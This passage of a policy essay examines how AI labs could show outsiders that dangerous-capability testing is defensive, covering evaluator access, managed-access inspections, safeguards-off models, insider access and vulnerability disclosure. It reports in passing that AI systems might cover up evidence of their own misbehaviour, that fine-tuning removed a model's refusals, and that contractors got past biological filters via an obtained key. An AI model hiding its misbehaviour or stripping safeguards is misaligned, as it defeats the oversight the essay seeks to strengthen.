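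Anthropic went further in October, giving six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot block their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that it can still require them to remove some sensitive findings. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

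The first results appeared in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose the removals and describe in general terms what was missing. That is much better than silence, but a reader in Beijing would still have to take the conclusions on trust.

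Access to internal records made a difference. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought the company might already have crossed its own warning threshold. A company could also describe a biology result accurately but make it sound more reassuring than the evidence justified.

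### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

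In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and criticised the company's use of a staff survey. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published these criticisms. But Anthropic can end the arrangement, which is a weakness, and a foreign government would notice that METR and Anthropic are both American.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" companies' claims about whether AI systems might escape human control, because there are no settled methods for measuring this. She argues that companies should instead publish their evidence so that many people can examine it.

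This objection is weaker when the question is whether a weapons test is defensive. An auditor doesn't need a new science to find out who commissioned a test, who paid for it and who received the results, because accountants and investigators already establish such facts from contracts, invoices and emails. METR's reviews in 2026 dealt with other questions, so a company could let its existing evaluators see a great deal without them learning much about why it runs its tests.

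More access would also make evaluators more attractive to spies. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and in May they searched its systems for weaknesses. METR (2026) believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know which company they are working with. An inspector who checked contracts and access records for evidence of purpose, without handling the model, would have less worth stealing.

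### What government institutes have tested

The British and US government institutes began testing models before release in 2024. That year they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published reports that covered biological and cyber abilities. In 2025 OpenAI gave the British institute versions of its models with the safeguards turned off, and details of how the safeguards worked. The same access would be just as useful to a government that wanted those biological or cyber abilities for itself.

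A presidential order of June 2026 invites companies to submit their most advanced models for US government testing up to 30 days before release. PPC Land reports that a draft had proposed 90 days. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes the testing framework that followed in August, which includes confidentiality rules, "trusted partners" and a classified threshold. Companies may well give the government better evidence under these rules, but the public will see less of it.

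An allied institute adds a second opinion and can disagree with Washington more easily than an American agency could. But Britain and the United States have shared intelligence for decades, so a Chinese official might treat their institutes as one. Both institutes belong to an international network that began in 2024 with ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. The network has compared testing methods, but it does not inspect companies, and China was not a founding member. Singapore or Kenya could still provide testers whom undecided governments might find easier to believe.

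### New duties to let outsiders in

Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each will also form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models.

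Another task due by the end of the year is a plan for technical controls in areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls should follow in January. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) lists company board reviews for the same month.

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the task force overseeing it. Even if the auditors are excellent, a rival will notice that the country's most senior intelligence official set their timetable.

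Amodei wants Congress to make outside checks compulsory. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include such evaluators, along with separate requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing. A law could remove the weakness that Gyges identified by preventing companies from dismissing evaluators over unwelcome reports, just as a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. To reduce foreign suspicion, the law would also have to let evaluators examine who commissions dangerous-capability tests and who receives the results.

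Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require access, which may include source code. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

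The European Commission is independent of the US and Chinese governments, so its findings could influence undecided governments. But the EU AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission could therefore examine an American company's commercial model and still be unable to find out how the US government uses it.

### How chemical inspectors protect secrets

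Wasil and colleagues describe how the first START treaty on nuclear weapons let American and Russian inspectors stay permanently at certain sites in each other's countries. Inspectors checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item that the treaty limited, and could ignore anything smaller because missiles are big. AI models have no comparable feature, and inspectors would have to examine records that also contain secrets.

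The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem through managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets while letting inspectors answer their question. The treaty's annex on verification sets out how it works in a challenge inspection, the kind that one member can demand if it suspects another:

1. The suspicious government names the site and explains its concern. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of them vote to do so within 12 hours.
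2. The OPCW gives the host at least 12 hours' notice before its inspectors enter the country. The two sides settle the boundary of the site, and inspectors monitor the exits so that nobody can quietly drive the evidence away.
3. The host briefs the inspectors on the site and points out sensitive areas. It must let them inside the boundary within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
4. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals relevant to the treaty. It may also ask the inspectors to choose some of the buildings at random instead of entering them all.
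5. If the host refuses full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the item has nothing to do with the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.
6. The inspectors have up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more. Their report describes what they found and how well the host cooperated.

The fifth step matters most because a host can keep a secret but must still answer the question in some other way. If the host doesn't, inspectors can report the failure.

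Governments have tested these rules mainly in practice exercises, because no member demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. In real plants, the OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections, which companies accept without losing their trade secrets. This is good evidence that inspection is compatible with commercial secrecy, but weaker evidence that the method would still work in a bitter dispute between two major powers.

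### Applying managed access to a laboratory

Suppose inspectors visit Larkfield AI, the invented company from the example declaration. They want to know whether its 21 tests had the purposes it declared, and whether anyone used the results for something else. They don't need to know how to make a pathogen or how Larkfield trains its models.

| Question | What the inspectors see | What Larkfield may cover |
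|---|---|---|
| Who asked for each test and paid for it? | Contracts, invoices and the emails that commissioned it | Prices and unrelated customers |
| Was the test what Larkfield declared? | A random selection of test files | Dangerous questions and answers |
| Who used the safeguards-off models? | Names or staff numbers, dates and the project for each session | The model file and what users typed |
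| Who received the results? | Distribution lists and records of files leaving the company | The results themselves |
| What did Larkfield do next? | Minutes of the meeting that chose the safeguards | Plans for other products |

The visit would begin with an order to preserve records. Larkfield would stop all deletion and give the inspectors a hash of its access logs, so that they could detect any later changes to them. The inspectors would then choose which test files to open. If Larkfield had redacted a passage, a biologist acceptable to both sides could read it on a computer with no outside connection and tell the inspectors only whether it matched the declared description. The biologist should already work on dangerous pathogens, so that they learn as little as possible from the passage.

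Random selection would save time and keep most of the files closed, but inspectors could miss a misdescribed test. If Larkfield had misdescribed two of its 21 tests, inspectors who checked seven at random would have a 57% chance of finding at least one, and checking ten would raise the chance to 74%. A company that valued its reputation might not take that risk of being caught, though a state weapons programme might.

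Random selection also covers only the tests that Larkfield has declared. To find an undeclared test, inspectors would have to look at records the company keeps for other reasons, such as payroll, contractors' invoices and computing use. They should also interview staff without managers present, because a researcher's memory of an odd request from a visitor could be more useful than any log.

A foreign inspector may also need a US export licence, as Anthropic's foreign staff did for a time in June 2026. Contracts and minutes would raise fewer difficulties, which is another reason to inspect them first.

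The best first team would probably include an accountant, an investigator and a biologist, with at least two of them from countries allied to neither the United States nor China. It could visit at a company's invitation, as foreign experts have visited biodefence laboratories, but the team should choose which files it examines. Larkfield should also agree in advance that the team will publicly list every kind of record it asked for but did not see.

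### Can technology replace trust?

Larkfield could keep its access records in a tamper-evident log, in which each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry would then alter every hash that follows. If Larkfield sent the latest hash to reviewers in several countries every day, they could later detect any rewriting of the earlier record. Browser makers have relied on public logs of this kind for years to catch fraudulent website certificates.

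However, the log cannot show what nobody entered in it. If Larkfield copied a safeguards-off model to a computer without logging, the log would show nothing wrong. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, so companies should keep the logs where the models being tested cannot alter them.

A test could keep each side's secrets from the other by running in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read what is inside. An institute would put in its secret questions and a company its secret model, and only the score would come out. The chip also signs a record of the program it ran, so both sides can check that nobody substituted another one. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the British institute, using the small public model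 GPT-2 in place of a secret one.

Enclaves are not ready for use between rivals. In 2025 academic researchers broke the protections of several leading enclave systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacks required physical access to the computer, which a laboratory under inspection would have. The inspectors could bring their own computer, but then the laboratory would worry that they might steal its model. For now, enclaves are better suited to a company and an institute that already trust each other fairly well.

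Even a perfect enclave would prove only that a particular model got a particular score, so the inspectors would still need to see the contracts and distribution lists.

### When a security agency helps with the test

Security agencies can make tests much better because their specialists may know from classified records which steps earlier weapons programmes failed at. They can then judge whether a model's advice would help someone get past those steps, while a civilian biologist may have to guess. The US institute works with defence and intelligence agencies for this reason, and the June order told the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities.

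The same specialists make the test look worse from abroad because they know how to use the results, work for the government that a rival fears, and cannot discuss what they do. Explaining why he had postponed the order, President Trump said, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" (Fortune, 2026). He was talking about the burden on American companies, but a Chinese official could easily think he was describing what the tests are for.

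Companies and governments can do more by controlling what the agencies receive than by leaving them out. Leaving them out would make the tests less accurate, and the agencies could still study a model in secret. Weapons specialists could write the marking scheme and train civilian graders without getting the transcripts or the model with its safeguards off. If they have to see a particular answer, the laboratory can record who saw it and why. Inspectors could check those records without reading the answer.

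A general rule would also be less alarming than private arrangements. If security agencies took part in 60% of defensive programmes and 90% of offensive ones, the observer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a testing programme is offensive would raise that estimate to about 14% on learning that an agency had taken part. If the law required agencies to test every advanced model, the observer would learn nothing about any one company from their presence, and the estimate would stay at 10%. The observer might still worry about what the government learned from all those tests.

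Governments have had to combine these roles before. The American agency that escorted Soviet and then Russian arms inspectors became part of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 1998, about a year before the new agency began secretly building an imitation anthrax plant. Its staff included people who knew how to reassure a rival, but nobody declared the plant. An AI institute that works with security agencies could avoid repeating this if a separate office that does no testing had the authority to see every project and decide what to declare.

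## What should happen to the models, questions and materials that testing leaves behind?

A defensive tester should keep dangerous material only in the amount, at the level of capability and for the time needed to answer the test's stated question. This rule adapts the Biological Weapons Convention's limit on the types and quantities of an agent that a state may keep. Checking whether a tester follows it would help outsiders judge whether the testing is defensive, because a weapons programme would want to keep its best models and attack plans after the test. AI companies have written a good deal about protecting their models from theft, but their controls on people who already have access look weaker.

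### Models that do not refuse

Anthropic makes a safeguards-off version of each model it releases as a product. Its February 2026 risk report lists other uses for these versions besides dangerous-capability tests. Staff use them to write training examples for the filters that block harmful content and to play knowledgeable users in automated safety audits, but generally not for programming or everyday advice. Training a filter is clearly protective, although it leaves the company with a collection of harmful text to guard.

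If someone stole a model file, it would hardly matter whether that version refused dangerous requests, because the thief could remove the refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, cut one model's refusals to almost none with a single extra stage of training. Refusals matter much more when the danger is a person with a login, because an employee who can use a version without safeguards can ask it for help with a weapon without stealing a file or bypassing a filter.

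The security levels companies promise mostly concern theft and customer misuse. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promised to maintain its existing protections, called ASL-3, for models that could help people with basic training make known weapons. For models that could replace the experts needed for new weapons, it recommended that the whole industry reach roughly SL4, the second-highest level on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. A company at SL4 could probably stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic itself promised only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, saying it could not commit to the industry-wide standard alone.

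Outside testers can work with a less restricted model without keeping it. SecureBio had access to two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the biological filters off. A company could similarly give its own testers access for a named project, with an end date. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends checking who users are before giving them the riskier tools, partly because this makes it possible to oversee what they do.

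Anthropic also makes Claude Gov, a version that refuses less often in classified government work. In the February report, the company found that Claude Gov cooperated with apparent misuse significantly more than the ordinary model, in some cases more than the company had intended. A foreign official could easily mistake Claude Gov for a test version, or suspect that a test version was meant for the government. Anthropic should declare Claude Gov and its test versions separately, and say whether Claude Gov still refuses to help with biological weapons.

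### A model made worse on purpose

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and retrain, Wallace and colleagues at the company studied how dangerous an attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They removed the model's refusals, then used OpenAI's best training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

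The biology version of gpt-oss improved on many tests, but it scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and o3 itself fell short of the company's "High" threshold. The biology version was at most slightly ahead of other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI kept the retrained versions internal. It published only an outline of the method.

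METR (2025) reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave it a detailed description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on another model. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. When METR asked what result would have counted as "High", OpenAI replied that it had fixed thresholds in advance but did not share them.

This is fairly good evidence of a protective purpose, because the study addressed a specific decision and outsiders saw some of the most sensitive material. A thief would also have gained little from the retrained model beyond saving the cost of training it, because the original was about to become public and o3 was already on sale. Retraining one of today's strongest models in the same way would produce something much more dangerous. Once the company had made its decision, it would need a new reason to keep that model, and a promise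 to delete it would be stronger than a promise not to release it.

When Meta tested its Code World Model, it avoided creating a version retrained to be more dangerous. But Meta then released the original model for anyone to retrain, without having measured how dangerous retraining could make it.

### Question sets and their answers

An attacker could study a stolen question set or use it to train a model. Wallace and colleagues used several public sets of biology questions as training material. A leak also spoils the test, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the skill being tested.

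SecureBio left overtly hazardous material out of the 322 questions in its Virology Capabilities Test. The test is available to company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, according to *Latest from the FMF*, an update from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The Forum planned to hold back a newer set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats until reviewers had checked it for information hazards.

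SecureBio has further rules for the tests it runs on companies' behalf. As SecureBio explains in its published principles, it:

- keeps some questions entirely to itself, and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the ones it has shared;
- does not give companies the answers or marking schemes;
- reports only overall scores, so that developers cannot train for particular questions;
- puts unique strings of text in its files, which help it to find leaked copies;
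- forbids companies to train on any part of a test.

These rules limit the damage if a company breaks its promise, which makes them stronger than controls that depend on a promise. SecureBio also shares a collection of biology papers with researchers who want to remove dangerous knowledge from models. Applicants fill in a form with their names, institutions and collaborators, and agree not to pass the papers on. According to the form, they should send an email if the data has not arrived within 24 hours, which suggests that the checks are light.

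### Transcripts, attack plans and trial results

A transcript can be more dangerous than a question set because it may contain a workable plan and show which wording got the model to write it. Laboratories cannot sort harmful transcripts from harmless ones by looking for refusals. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes refused a task and then gave a partly correct answer.

Many people also handle the plans written in uplift trials. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that two outside firms, Sepal AI and Mercor, supplied the participants for one of Anthropic's trials, and that Deloitte graded the participants' plans. A graded plan is probably the worst of these documents to lose, since the grades and comments would show a thief which plan to follow and what to correct. A laboratory could store the grades separately from the plans and, after checking the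 grading, delete all but the few plans it needs to train new graders.

The laboratory should also decide, before it knows the results, who may see them. The Frontier Model Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio funded a large laboratory trial, and the Forum gave an independent board of biosafety and security experts the job of reviewing all results before publication. The Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends sharing detailed findings only with trusted experts, and private question sets only with those who need them for a decision. The laboratory cannot make participants forget what they learned, however, so the choice of task matters more than how it handles the documents.

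### Laboratory material

Most laboratory trials use harmless stand-ins, such as the bacteria at Los Alamos, which testers can destroy by routine sterilisation. If testers made a real agent, its theft could lead directly to deaths, and a thief could grow more of a living agent from even a tiny amount.

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits each country to one tonne in total of the most restricted chemicals, which include sarin and VX, for all permitted purposes. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of them a year for research or medicine does not have to declare this production, but the exemption does not cover protective work. Testers who made a nerve agent to check a model's instructions, and called the work protective, could not rely on the exemption. The BWC sets no such figures, so testers working with biological agents would have to justify each sample.

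A laboratory can at least count its physical samples, but only if someone has listed them. In 2014, scientists clearing a storeroom on a US government campus in Maryland found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s that were not in any records. The government destroyed them the next year while World Health Organization officials watched.

### A short test, applied to two companies

For a model file, reasonable measures of quantity are how many copies exist, how many people can use it and how many months it is kept. Each increase gives someone another chance to steal or misuse the file, even though a hundred copies are no more useful to its owner than one. "Type" can refer to how capable the model is and whether it refuses harmful requests.

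The table applies this idea to two invented companies, Larkfield AI (from the example declaration) and Tarn Systems. Each has kept one kind of safeguards-off model.

| Question | Larkfield AI | Tarn Systems |
|---|---|---|
| What is it needed for? | To check, after each update, that the biology filter still blocks what the model could otherwise provide | "To understand biological risk" |
| Would something less dangerous do? | No. A model that refuses would hide gaps in the filter, and Larkfield has not trained this one further in biology | Yes. The ordinary safeguards-off version had already crossed Tarn's threshold, but Tarn went on to train it in pathogen design |
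| How many copies and users are there? | One copy and nine users, all on the filter team | Four copies, one of them at a defence contractor, and 160 users |
| When will it go? | When Larkfield withdraws the product | No date. Tarn released the product 14 months ago |

Larkfield passes, even though it may keep its model for years, because it needs the model for as long as the product is on sale. Tarn fails on all four questions, though it may have no hostile aim. Its staff might have found the model useful and never thought to delete it. But Tarn's stated purpose does not explain the extra training or the contractor's copy, so an outsider would be right to ask for another explanation.

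A company could cheat by writing a question so broad that it would justify keeping anything, so reviewers should accept a question only if it specifies a decision and a result that would change that decision. The OpenAI study would have met the requirement to specify a decision, but without seeing the thresholds, outsiders could not check whether it specified such a result.

### Can a laboratory prove that it has deleted a file?

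Chemical weapons are easier to account for. The owner declares what it has and where. Inspectors check the stock against the declaration, then stay at the destruction plant to confirm that the same amount goes in. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared. These checks cannot show that a member declared all its weapons. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals in 2013 and 2014, but international investigators later concluded that its government had used sarin in 2017.

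Witnesses who watch a company delete a model cannot see whether a copy remains on another computer. A company that still has the original model can also make another version with the safeguards off. Even so, deletion leaves fewer things to steal, and if the deleted model needed expensive further training, rebuilding it would take a large computing run, which should appear in the company's records.

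A company can make deletion more convincing by encrypting the model from the start and splitting the key among five people, some of them outsiders, so that any three can unlock it. If three of them later destroy their parts in front of witnesses, the other two cannot recover the file. But the model has to be unlocked to run, and someone could copy it then. Inspectors would therefore need records of all access to the file from its creation, as well as proof of its deletion.

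Deleting models too soon can also prevent a laboratory from correcting its results. METR reports that an early version of one of OpenAI's biology tests overstated how well models did, and that OpenAI corrected the test and ran all the models again. It could not have rerun the models if it had already deleted them.

A sensible compromise is to lock one copy away for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and open it only for a named retest that an outside key-holder has approved. For a model that has had worst-case training, the company could instead delete the model and lock away the training data and instructions, so that anyone who wanted the model back would have to pay to train it again. But instructions are much easier to smuggle out than a model file, so this works best when the training is expensive and the method is already widely known.

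### The people who already have access

Tucker thought trusted insiders were a greater danger to biodefence laboratories than burglars. Background checks reduce this risk but do not remove it. As examples, Tucker cited Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who both became spies. By June 2004, the United States had approved more than 11,000 people to work with its most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins.

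Anthropic's lapse with its contractors involved far more people. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 contractors could use its models without the biological filters over eleven months, and that outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these contractors. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped flagged conversations from being recorded.

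Anthropic could investigate only because it still had the raw transcripts. It used a model to search them, and staff then read the 62 flagged conversations that had not come from its own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. They found no clearly concerning misuse. This is a good reason not to delete transcripts as soon as a test ends, though a company could allow only investigators to see them.

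In a separate incident, a few contractors used a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological filters. Stronger protection against theft of model files would not have helped, because nobody stole one.

Anthropic's policy already describes better controls. It recommends that companies whose AI can do most of their research adopt restrictions that bind even the chief executive. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development. Companies should apply both controls now to models with their safeguards turned off. No tester should be able to turn off the logging, and a second person should approve any copy. Tucker also wanted biodefence scientists to sign a code of conduct requiring them to report forbidden work, and to have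 confidential channels for doing so. In an AI company, those channels should lead to someone outside the team that ordered the test.

Tighter security can make a programme look more suspicious. Tucker observed that the access rules the United States introduced after 2001 made its biodefence research less transparent just when other countries needed reassurance. An AI company that cuts the users of a dangerous model from 160 to nine will be safer, but fewer people will be able to expose a hidden project. The company should let at least one of the nine answer to an outside body.

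## Why is cyber testing harder to show as defensive?

A successful hacking test can produce a working weapon, an exploit that breaks into the same software wherever it runs, whereas most biology tests produce text, and anyone who wanted a weapon would still have to make it. No treaty bans owning exploits, and several governments openly prepare to use them. A company's best evidence of a defensive purpose is therefore what it does with a flaw after finding it, especially whom it tells first.

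### A weapon that expires

Testers often have to show that a software flaw is real by writing an exploit that takes advantage of it. Programmers get many reports of crashes that turn out to be harmless, and a working exploit helps persuade them to start on a repair. A defender therefore has a good reason to make exactly what an attacker wants. The exploit is easy to copy, and a thief can use it without the skill of the person or model that wrote it.

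A laboratory can make an exploit useless by telling people about it, which it cannot do with a recipe for anthrax. The exploit stops working once the software's owner has repaired the flaw and users have installed the repair. If the software is open-source, meaning that anyone can read its code, even a hostile government can check the repair.

The law helps less here than in biology. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to outlaw making hacking tools for criminal use, with an exception for authorised testing, but it does not require states to give up their own hacking tools. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed that states should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly, but this norm is voluntary. The US military's Cyber Command and Britain's National Cyber Force both conduct offensive operations.

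If a rival government accuses an American company of helping to make biological weapons, the company can at least point to a ban that the US government has accepted. If the accusation is that the company supplies exploits to the National Security Agency (NSA), it has no such ban to cite, because supplying them could be legal. Rival officials may therefore start out far more suspicious of a cyber test than of a biology test.

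### Telling the owner

Security researchers usually handle a new flaw through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's owner privately and publishes the details later. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out the company's version:

1. A human researcher generally confirms what the model found. Anthropic then sends the owner a report, labelled as the work of AI, with a suggested repair if it has one.
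2. The owner has a fixed time to act. Until the end of 2026 this is 90 days. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027 it falls to 30 days for the most serious ones and 45 for the rest, with a possible extension of 14 days.
3. If the owner does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
4. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is seven days.
5. Anthropic tells the public when the owner releases a repair or the time runs out, whichever comes first. It generally waits another 30 days after a repair before publishing full technical details, so that users can install it.

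OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) also commits that company to reporting flaws in other people's software to the owners.

Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser is a simple example of the process. Claude found 22 flaws in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them high-severity (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Firefox has users all over the world, so a repair protects people in Shanghai as well as in San Francisco.

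Each report is some evidence of defensive intent, because a company that wanted these flaws for attacks would lose them by reporting them. But a dishonest company could report the ordinary flaws and keep the best. Anthropic's policy also has no rule on whether a government may learn of a flaw before the owner does, which is the question a rival would most want answered.

Some software flaws affect many companies at once. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. The affected companies prepared fixes in secret and released them together that July, though the details leaked about two weeks later. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares that episode with a group of flaws from October 2026 and expects many more such cases, because people using AI are now examining the same foundational code. Whoever finds such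 a flaw has to choose which companies, in which countries, to warn early.

### When a government decides whether to tell

The US government has its own procedure for flaws that its agencies know about, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. "Equities" here means the competing interests at stake. The White House published the charter in November 2017:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw not yet publicly known submits it to the process. The NSA runs the secretariat.
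2. Other agencies have five working days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw, and specialists from those that do discuss what to do.
3. A board from ten departments and agencies, including the CIA and the Commerce Department, weighs the options. It considers how many people use the product and how likely others are to find the flaw, then compares the danger with the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations.
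4. If the board decides to disclose, the government aims to tell the owner within seven working days. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it looks at the case again every year. An agency that disagrees can take the matter to the National Security Council.

The board can also choose something in between, such as telling allied governments through classified channels. The charter allows exceptions too, for example where an agency has signed a confidentiality agreement with a company.

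In its first public figures, the US government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, including ten it had decided in earlier years to keep secret. It did not say how many it still held. Keeping a flaw secret can cause serious harm if the exploit leaks. The NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch in March, after a warning from the NSA, but many users had not installed it. In May, criminals used the exploit to spread the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

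The charter openly discusses a subject that most governments avoid. But it also confirms to foreign officials, in writing, that the US government may use a flaw it knows about for spying. Reporting a flaw to the owner tends to make it useless to an attacker, but if it is reported only to the government, it stays useful until officials decide to disclose it.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report security flaws to a ministry within two days of learning of them. Microsoft has suggested that the rule could help the Chinese state stockpile flaws for attacks. Chinese officials could likewise suspect that a laboratory that reports flaws to the American government first is helping it stockpile them.

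### The early release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It did not put the model on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company gave selected defenders early access so they could repair their systems before other companies built similar models.

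Eleven organisations, all based in the United States, joined at the launch. They were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

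Three of the first repairs were in open-source software:

- OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it.
- FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.
- The Linux kernel, the core of the system on most of the world's servers, had several flaws that together gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

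Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. At that point, the company was inviting about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, from over 15 countries.

Financial supervisors were among those who complained about being left out. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately pressed to receive the findings. The partners themselves had initially asked for the confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic later loosened, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*.

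China was outside the programme. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, describes private fear in China of a closed American model that it could not use. In August the state-run China Daily asserted in *From the PRISM scandal to AI weaponization* (2026) that the United States had added AI to its "cyberwarfare toolkit". In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability that endangered Chinese infrastructure. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

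Chinese officials could find evidence that the programme is defensive and evidence that it is offensive. The Linux repairs protect Chinese servers too, and Anthropic would hardly have sought them if it wanted to attack those servers. But the launch announcement also said that "the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", and mentioned talks with American officials about the model's offensive and defensive capabilities. The Pentagon has since used Mythos to find and repair flaws in government systems, but Chinese analysts cannot check that this is its only use of the model.

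Anthropic's most useful step for a sceptic was to publish a ledger of its findings. Each entry contains a cryptographic hash of one finding, the same kind of commitment that could fix a test's pass marks in advance. *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the contents of the hashed document, which are a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a separate hash of the demonstration exploit. Anthropic publishes the document when the disclosure period ends and never removes a hash, so a finding that it withdrew or never reported would stay visible.

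The ledger is weaker evidence of timing. Its commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, and the company updates the ledger in occasional batches. An outsider can therefore be sure only that a finding existed by the time its batch appeared, and cannot rule out that someone else had it for months beforehand.

The ledger is also incomplete. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. It had reported 5,087 of them to the owners, who had repaired 629 as far as it knew. The ledger had 7,349 entries, so most of the possible flaws had no public hash.

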